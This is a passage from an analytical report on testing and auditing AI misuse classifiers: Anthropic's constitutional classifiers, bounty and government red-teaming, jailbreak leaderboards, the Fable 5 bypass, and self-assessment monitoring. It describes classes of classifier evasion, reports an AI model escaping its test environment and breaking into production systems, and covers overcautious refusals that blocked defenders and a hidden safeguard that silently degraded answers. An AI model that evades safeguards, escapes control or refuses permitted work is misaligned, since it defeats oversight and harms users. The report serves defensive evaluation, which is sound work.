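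2. A language model without safety training writes requests of each kind and answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software varies these examples, for instance by translating or paraphrasing them, and an automated red team adds attempted jailbreaks.
4. The developers train the classifiers on the results, together with a large collection of ordinary harmless text.

Developers cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data, as Anthropic did when it revised Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. An auditor can look for coverage gaps by reading the rules. But the classifier learns only from the generated examples, which may contain accidental patterns like the formatting shortcut in Anthropic's experimental classifiers.

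The first version had two classifiers. One read the prompt, and the other read only the answer and estimated at every token whether the finished answer would be harmful. If the second classifier's score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer, but it couldn't take back text the user had already seen.

### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants on the security-testing platform HackerOne to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report and told participants how the system was built. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total.

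A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unprotected model would typically give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half of those details, though nine reports answered more than six questions at that level. No report answered more than five questions in full detail.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Suppose there are ten steps, and an attacker gets a usable answer about each one 60% of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The true chance would be higher, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on similar ones, and an attacker can try again.

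Many of the best reports exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some contained very long answers, which collected points without being especially dangerous. Another report appeared to have answered everything because a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. An auditor who studied only the classifier's weights could not have found this bug.

The prototype was also unusable as a product because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version on rules about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, measured on 5,000 conversations, and compute use by 23.7%. Human red-teamers in the study attacked only the prototype, which withstood them.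 According to Anthropic's later summary, a bounty programme for the first generation found a universal jailbreak.

### Judging answers together with their prompts

Further trials showed how much the prototype's strictness had mattered. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a first-generation system with thresholds suited to ordinary use. It refused 0.073% of live traffic, about a six-hundredth of the prototype's rate. Red teamers found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each jailbreak.

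Cunningham and colleagues identify two classes of weakness. The input classifier could miss a harmful request whose parts were scattered through a longer, harmless text. The output classifier could miss a harmful answer that was recognisable only alongside its prompt, much as the film forum's filter had to classify "It was the butler" without the question.

These attacks also made the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive unreliable instructions, but the gap between the two scores suggests attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

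Anthropic replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. It needed no special training because the researchers ran the existing input classifier on the growing conversation. Red teamers found one jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions, which took them 100 hours.

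### The January 2026 system

To reduce compute, the third system put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. The smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. With newer models and more efficient software, this cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier.

The fourth system, described in January 2026, uses an activation probe for the first stage. It monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

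final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Both scores are totals before the sigmoid function is applied, so they can be negative. Suppose the system blocks any exchange whose final score is above 0. (This threshold and the scores below are invented.) If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, and the system blocks the exchange. If the classifier gives −3 instead, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and the exchange passes because the classifier's score is negative enough to outweigh the probe's.

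The probe therefore affects the verdict twice, because it decides which exchanges reach the classifier and its score also counts toward the final sum. If an exchange scores just high enough to be passed on, the probe's low score is still included in that sum. A blind spot in the probe can therefore weaken both stages.

Cunningham and colleagues still had a good reason to combine the probe with the Haiku classifier, because each could catch attacks the other missed. They compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, written by people whose attempts had not been used in training. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and their scores agreed less than those of two separate text classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with Haiku's let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for these comparisons on the same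 test data, which favours the combinations slightly, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

### Twenty-one vulnerabilities in four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per attempt. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The 95% intervals in the table are calculated from these figures and assume that every attempt on a system had the same small, independent chance of success.

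| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Compute, oldest = 100 | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
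| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If a trial of this size would produce λ vulnerabilities on average, the chance of finding none is *e*^(−λ), and the chance of finding one or none is (1 + λ)*e*^(−λ). The upper limit for λ is 5.57, where the chance of finding one or none is 2.5%. The lower limit is 0.025, where the chance of finding at least one is 2.5%. Dividing both limits by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts.

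That range includes 0.019, the oldest system's rate, so the trial can't rule out that the newest system is just as vulnerable. If the two were equally vulnerable, their 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the newest about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were as vulnerable as the oldest system, a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

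Even these calculations are generous, because the attempts were not independent. One person may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so 198,000 attempts contain far fewer separate ideas. The trials also differed in ways unrelated to the classifiers. The four systems protected three different Claude models. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the third system, and some questions in the 2025 programme had been much harder than others, with between 4 and more than 30 successful reports per question. Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

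Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the first vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than in any other system. This comparison favours systems with few vulnerabilities, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if all are equally hard. The average discovery time for the third system was 33 hours, slightly longer than the final system's 30.

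The reduction in compute is much better established. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which it scored live traffic without blocking anything. This rate is well below the 0.38% reported in 2025, but slightly above the rates of the second and third systems.

The bounty results also left out some successful attacks. No participant found a jailbreak that made the third system answer every question in detail similar to an unprotected model's. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper does not report whether the same experts attacked the final system. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had defeated leading classifiers at Anthropic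 and OpenAI using only information about whether each input was blocked or allowed. It also reported that both companies had been told beforehand and had added mitigations.

### What government testers received

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test safeguards under voluntary agreements with both companies. In September 2025 the companies described what they had shared, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received internal tools and details of the safeguards.

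Anthropic gave both institutes prototypes before launch and successive versions afterwards. It also supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to protected ones. The institutes received descriptions of the architecture, lists of known vulnerabilities and the detailed content policy, including specific prohibited requests, and could see live classifier scores.

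The testers found several classes of weakness. Text inside a conversation could influence the classifier's judgement of it, which Anthropic patched. The classifiers also failed to recognise some disguised content, and Anthropic improved its detection. After one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the architecture, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and not others of the same class. Anthropic does not name the new design, but it could be the exchange classifier, which addresses a class of weakness that the testers had found.

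AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI had access to prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, the internal biology policy and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. OpenAI also switched off particular safeguards during testing so that AISI could study parts of the system separately, which outside testers usually can't do.

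AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers and began testing its monitors against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found. Other reports described faults outside the classifier, as the 128-token bug had been. Harmful material could enter or leave the product by routes that the moderation system didn't check, so OpenAI changed the product's configuration.

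According to OpenAI, by the end of testing, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one. That is a reasonable argument for monitoring accounts as well as individual messages, though it is weaker for attackers with many accounts.

CAISI's published work at OpenAI mostly addressed a different problem, whether outsiders could take over ChatGPT Agent while it worked for a user. CAISI received early access to the product and later tested the released version. It found two new software vulnerabilities and combined them with an attack on the agent itself. The combined attack worked about half the time despite several AI-based protections. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

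### Measuring safeguards by effort and cost

UK AISI records how long its experts need to find vulnerabilities as well as how many they find, because a count doesn't distinguish one that took an afternoon from one that took a month. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but the time required to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the AISI researcher Davies, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

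Discovery times depend partly on luck. If the two models were equally hard to break, each time came from a single search, and the chance of success stayed constant from minute to minute, the second search would have about a 2% chance of taking at least 42 times as long as the first. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this pair, although AISI may have picked it because the contrast was so large. The UK government adds that protection still varies across companies. Davies found that more capable models were barely harder to jailbreak, and attributes the improvement to investment in safeguards.

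*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures the cost of jailbreaking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* announced it in July 2026. The researchers assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, and tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. The 360 harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of these areas.

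| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing systems than as actual prices. The $14,000 figure is also a statistical lower limit that depends on how much FAR.AI tested. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such combinations do. A larger trial with no successes would have raised the limit even if the systems were the same.

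The gap between the two pairs is too large to be due to chance, and it probably understates the weaker systems' problems. When people checked the automated grader on 600 responses, they found it had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to record 75%. In biology, where the grader missed about a third of successes, even a jailbreak that always worked would score below 75%. The errors can't be perfectly even, because the grader recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. It recorded none for Grok 4.5, which suggests a real improvement, but not that Grok 4.5 is secure in biology.

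The random and expert-chosen combinations exposed much the same weak points in Grok and Gemini. For poorly protected systems, then, a tester doesn't need inside information or much expertise to find them. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less conclusive because FAR.AI used only fixed attacks. It left out attacks that adapt to a system's responses, which it expects to work better against strong safeguards, and attacks that use a model's internals.

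The leaderboard tests whole systems, so it can't separate the effect of classifiers from the effect of the chatbot's training. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI. They recommend monitoring prompts, answers, written reasoning and activations, but they did not test systems with individual layers removed.

It also ranks systems only on harmful requests, so a system that refused everything would come first. Anthropic's 2025 prototype, with its 44% refusal rate, would have had an unfair advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index launched on 1 December, partly addresses this problem by combining tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, including under attack, with tests of whether they answer harmless ones.

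FAR.AI's July round predates several current models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, has results from November for newer ones. A single attempt had a 5.7% chance of getting past the safeguards against chemical misuse on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would give an attacker about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, unless the operator noticed and banned the account. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's, since a jailbreak that works once may fail on most other requests.

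Testers may eventually have a common scale for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade them by how much capability they give an attacker, how broadly they work and how easy they are to use. On such a scale, the five high-risk vulnerabilities in Anthropic's third system might not all have received the same grade.

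### Did privileged access find flaws sooner?

The testers in these trials had very different access.

| Testers | What they received beyond ordinary use of the system |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty participants | A description of the architecture in 2025, and sample questions with grading criteria in later programmes |
| AISI and CAISI at Anthropic | Prototypes, unprotected models, design details, known vulnerabilities, detailed policy and live classifier scores |
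| AISI at OpenAI | Prototypes, models with fewer guardrails, internal policy, the monitors' written reasoning, safeguards that could be switched off, and no bans |
| FAR.AI for its leaderboard | Nothing |

Government testers found some flaws before outsiders could have, because they had prototypes that the public couldn't use. They would have had this advantage even if they had seen only the prototypes' verdicts.

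It is harder to tell whether the additional information helped. OpenAI reports that it made testing more efficient and revealed failures that would have been much harder for attackers to find. Anthropic says the same kind of information helped testers focus on the most promising areas. Both companies were in a position to know, but neither published a comparison with an equally skilled team that lacked the information.

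The testing of ChatGPT Agent comes closest to comparing red teams with and without access to a system's internal reasoning. VentureBeat reports that 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 110 attempts, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. It also reports that red teams found seven universal exploits, and it attributes the more important findings to AISI, which could read the internal reasoning. But AISI's staff specialise in attacking AI systems and the biosafety researchers presumably did not, so the difference in results could be due to skill as easily as to access.

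The same difficulty applies to Anthropic's third system. The experts who defeated it had better tools than the bounty participants and put in substantial effort, but the footnote doesn't specify what access they had. Outside groups have also found serious problems in well-protected systems. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which FAR.AI then helped the companies address. The automated attack that AISI reported in February 2026 used only block-or-allow verdicts.

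Close contact with the developers may have mattered as much as the information. AISI met OpenAI's engineers about weekly, and both institutes were in daily contact with Anthropic at critical times, so their findings quickly reached people who could act on them. Independent researchers often lack such a channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a problem once they know about it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which does this kind of testing.

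None of these accounts mentions a red team that received a classifier's weights or activations. Even the government trials were grey-box tests. The probe in Anthropic's final system reads activations, but red-teamers attacked it through an ordinary API. Anthropic's own researchers had the weights of every version, but they report finding the two weaknesses in the first generation through adversarial testing, and they don't describe any attempt to find weaknesses by examining the classifiers' components.

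## Operators' records from live use

After launch, a classifier has to handle requests that no red team thought of. Usually only the operator has the logs needed to measure how well it does, so outsiders depend on what the operator publishes. The most detailed public record covers the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the US government forced offline three days after release.

### Fable 5's first three weeks

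On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers intended to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

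Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a narrower bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

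Accounts differ on what happened the next day. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

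Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but the announcement doesn't include a figure for this increase.

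The 99% figure is good evidence that the repair worked on the technique it was designed for, but almost no evidence about other techniques. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to favor the company.

### Had the classifier failed?

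Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same work. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, this use of the bypass would have given an attacker nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, agreed. She read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. Dozens of security specialists made a similar case in an open letter, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Senator Mark Warner accepted that export restrictions on such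 models may sometimes be justified, but criticised the administration for lacking clear rules and consistent standards.

Officials considered Amazon's findings "proof" of a security problem, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. One official told Axios that other models did not pose the same kind of threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the bypass. The evidence for this suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

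Amazon has said little in public except that governments often ask its advice about security risks. In private, Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with an order against only one of them.

However, the comparison with weaker models doesn't show whether the bypass also works on harder vulnerabilities. Those in Amazon's report were minor and already known, so weaker models could have found them either way. Officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do that other models couldn't. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no such capability, but the tests it describes only repeat the tasks in the report. Trying the bypass on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve would have been a more direct test.

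The dispute was also about what the classifier was supposed to block. In a follow-up post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users |
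| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging | Allow, with some false positives |

A request to find a vulnerability is high-risk if other widely available models can't find it, and low-risk if they can. The correct verdict can therefore change when another company releases a better model, so an auditor could not work it out from the request or the classifier's weights. The classifiers deliberately block only some low-risk requests, so an auditor who gets one through has not necessarily found a fault.

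### The safety margin

Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

A margin can also limit the damage from a jailbreak. In an invented example, a classifier scores a debugging request at 0.3, penetration testing at 0.6 and ransomware at 0.9, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2. If the classifier blocks requests that score above 0.5, the jailbreak gets penetration testing through, because its score falls to 0.4. If the threshold is 0.2, the jailbreak unlocks only the harmless debugging request. Anthropic believes that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were all of this minor kind.

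This protection depends on the jailbreak lowering the scores only slightly. It would be much weaker if the classifier had a shortcut as strong as WildGuard's reaction to refusals. To judge how much protection Fable 5's margin provides, auditors need to know how far successful attacks move the scores.

Much of the harm from overblocking fell on defenders. The open letter called Fable 5's guardrails a source of humour among security workers on launch day, when some could not get help with basic defensive tasks. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the retrained classifier made matters worse, because defenders code and debug every day and attackers can use other models. She also expects other American companies to face pressure to adopt oversensitive filters so that the government doesn't single them out.

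*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes such a refusal during an emergency. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud-based model, which refused the request. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, delayed the company's response. Bianco doesn't name the model that refused, so the incident isn't evidence about Fable 5 specifically.

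Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. These records would also help auditors, because the teams know which of their requests are legitimate and can recognise a false positive that the operator might count as a correct block.

The margin was widest in biology, where Anthropic blocked almost all queries at launch because it judged that Fable 5 could give substantial help to someone developing a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months.

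The August retraining cut biology reroutings by about 85%. Before it, Anthropic consulted internal and outside experts and wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses into the rules. Fable 5 can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

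The new classifier would reroute about 15 of every 100 requests that the June classifier rerouted. If the retraining didn't increase the number of misses, at least 85 of those 100 were requests that Anthropic was willing to let Fable 5 answer. But Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Without miss rates from before and after the retraining, outsiders can't tell whether the drop came entirely from fewer false alarms or partly from more misses.

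### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic and Amazon could disagree less about the next bypass if they had a common measure of severity. They are drafting one with Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic has published an early version, which scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
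| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it.

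Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on this axis makes the whole finding CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but it would score zero now because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would presumably also be rated CJS-0. Anthropic has just argued that a bypass was harmless, so it has an interest in a scale that rates that bypass as harmless. This doesn't make the scale wrong, and Amazon's part in drafting it is some protection against bias.

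The discoverability axis could also understate flaws that auditors find by reading a classifier's internals. A flaw that took an auditor months of specialist work to find, and that the auditor reported in confidence, would score zero for discoverability. But attackers might find it much more easily another way, such as by counting training labels.

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 tells users when its cybersecurity classifiers have blocked a request. At launch, Anthropic also included a safeguard that could make Fable 5 less effective without telling the user. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing chips for machine learning. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's description of this safeguard.

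The system card names three ways to do this: changing the prompt, steering the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The safeguard's stated purpose was to avoid speeding up AI development by competitors willing to violate Anthropic's terms. Willison objected to a model that silently spoils its answers to slow down research that conflicts with the company's goals. Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread anger among researchers.

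A safeguard like this would be very hard to audit from outside. Black-box audits rely on knowing which inputs the filter acted on, but here the tester would receive an answer either way and would have to decide whether it was worse than it should have been. If the intervention cut a model's success rate on some task from 80% to 60%, a tester would need about 80 attempts with the intervention and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Outsiders could not make this comparison because they have no access to a version without the intervention.

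Hidden interventions also prevent users from reporting false positives. People complained about Fable 5's biology classifier because they could see it switching models. A student who received a subtly worse explanation of chip design would probably conclude that Fable 5 was bad at the subject. Researchers who test the model's abilities could make the same mistake and publish the result.

Operators have a good reason to conceal safeguards from users, since every visible block gives an attacker information. The automated attack that UK AISI reported in February used only that information. But operators can still disclose the safeguards to auditors. An auditor with access to the deployed configuration could see that the system changes prompts or activations, then compare answers with the change switched on and off. OpenAI allowed something similar when it let UK AISI test with particular safeguards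 off.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

Anthropic has also introduced a hidden check that does not change Claude's answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved and whether Claude refused. It also assigns the case a priority for human review and explains the assessment in one sentence.

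This takes little compute because the model has already processed the conversation and can reuse the stored results. The extra compute is under 2%, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). The approach also uses chatbots' ability to identify harmful requests when asked directly, which Wang and colleagues noticed.

On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80 of every 100 harmful conversations and all its flags are correct. Self-assessment would catch 78% of those 80, or about 62. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 20,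 so its true recall could be between 62% and 82%.

A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking conversations, as the base-rate example showed. Anthropic instead groups flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several serious flags to its safety team, 凤凰网 reports. At that rate, if false flags were independent, an innocent account with 100 conversations would have less than a one in ten million chance of receiving ten. In practice they aren't independent, because a security company might trigger them all day, but its staff can explain their work.

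According to 凤凰网, when the researchers used self-assessment to block attacks immediately, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see when it had blocked them and try something else, whereas a check that runs in the background gives them no such feedback.

This result also bears on a criticism in O'Shei's (2026) *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*. A small external classifier may be worse at interpreting a conversation, but a prompt that has misled the main model hasn't necessarily misled the classifier. A model assessing its own conversation may still be influenced by whatever led it to cooperate. A 54% success rate is compatible with that concern, though it doesn't show how many of the successes happened for this reason. O'Shei expects operators to combine self-assessment with separate controls, and Anthropic already describes self-assessment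 as one layer among several.

The study is somewhat reassuring about gaps in training data. When trained without any examples of cyberattacks or of fraud, the model still recognised most of the misuse it had not seen, and its recall for fraud stayed above 80%. At a 1% false positive rate, recall rose with model size, from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. The 96% is higher than Fable 5's 78%, so the two figures presumably come from different tests.

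Zhang and colleagues report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, according to 凤凰网, and Anthropic reported them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These discoveries are good evidence that self-assessment works, but they also suggest that Anthropic's existing safeguards had been missing a great deal.

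### OpenAI's child-safety classifier

OpenAI published a more conventional record for the image classifier it released in November 2026 to detect child sexual abuse material. It offers the classifier free to vetted organisations, as one of the measures described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Unlike the fingerprint matching Apple planned, the classifier can flag pictures that nobody has identified before.

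Few outsiders can audit a classifier for child sexual abuse material, because possessing the test images is a crime in most places. Some developers train on real abuse material and others combine a nudity detector with an age estimator, and the two approaches miss different things. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, a buyer typically can't find out which approach a vendor uses. This makes the model card that OpenAI (2026) published with its classifier unusually valuable.

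OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct (1 / 0.52 ≈ 1.9). This ratio doesn't give the actual precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports results from three early users, which aren't comparable because they measure different things. At the AI company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a company may have reasons not to ban someone after a correct flag. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations,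 which is recall for one type of material. The precision measured at fal may not hold on another platform, because precision falls as abusive images become rarer.

The card also breaks down recall by race. The main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abusive images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as those of other children.

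In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and want it to investigate the cause and show improvement. They caution that children will be unequally protected in practice only if the test images resemble those in real use. They suspect that competing classifiers have similar biases, but outsiders can't check because those developers publish no model cards.

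The cause could be a shortage of training examples, poorer images, inconsistent labels or something the classifier learned, and recall figures can't show which. If the classifier merely gives images of Black children lower scores, a lower threshold would catch more of the abusive ones but also produce more false flags. If it can't distinguish abusive from harmless images of these children, it needs retraining. An auditor could investigate which problem it has from the scores, without access to the weights.

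The card's stated limits include the lack of common standards and the difficulty of working with such sensitive data. Rodriguez and colleagues add that OpenAI depends on third-party data sets and that US racial categories don't measure what people look like. A classifier trained on Britain's national database of abuse images would probably perform differently.

OpenAI's card is still more useful to an auditor than what Anthropic has published about Fable 5's classifiers, because nobody could have found the racial gap in an overall figure like "over 99%" or "85% fewer". Breaking down Fable 5's error rates by language, profession or type of request might reveal similar gaps.

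### Misses that nobody notices

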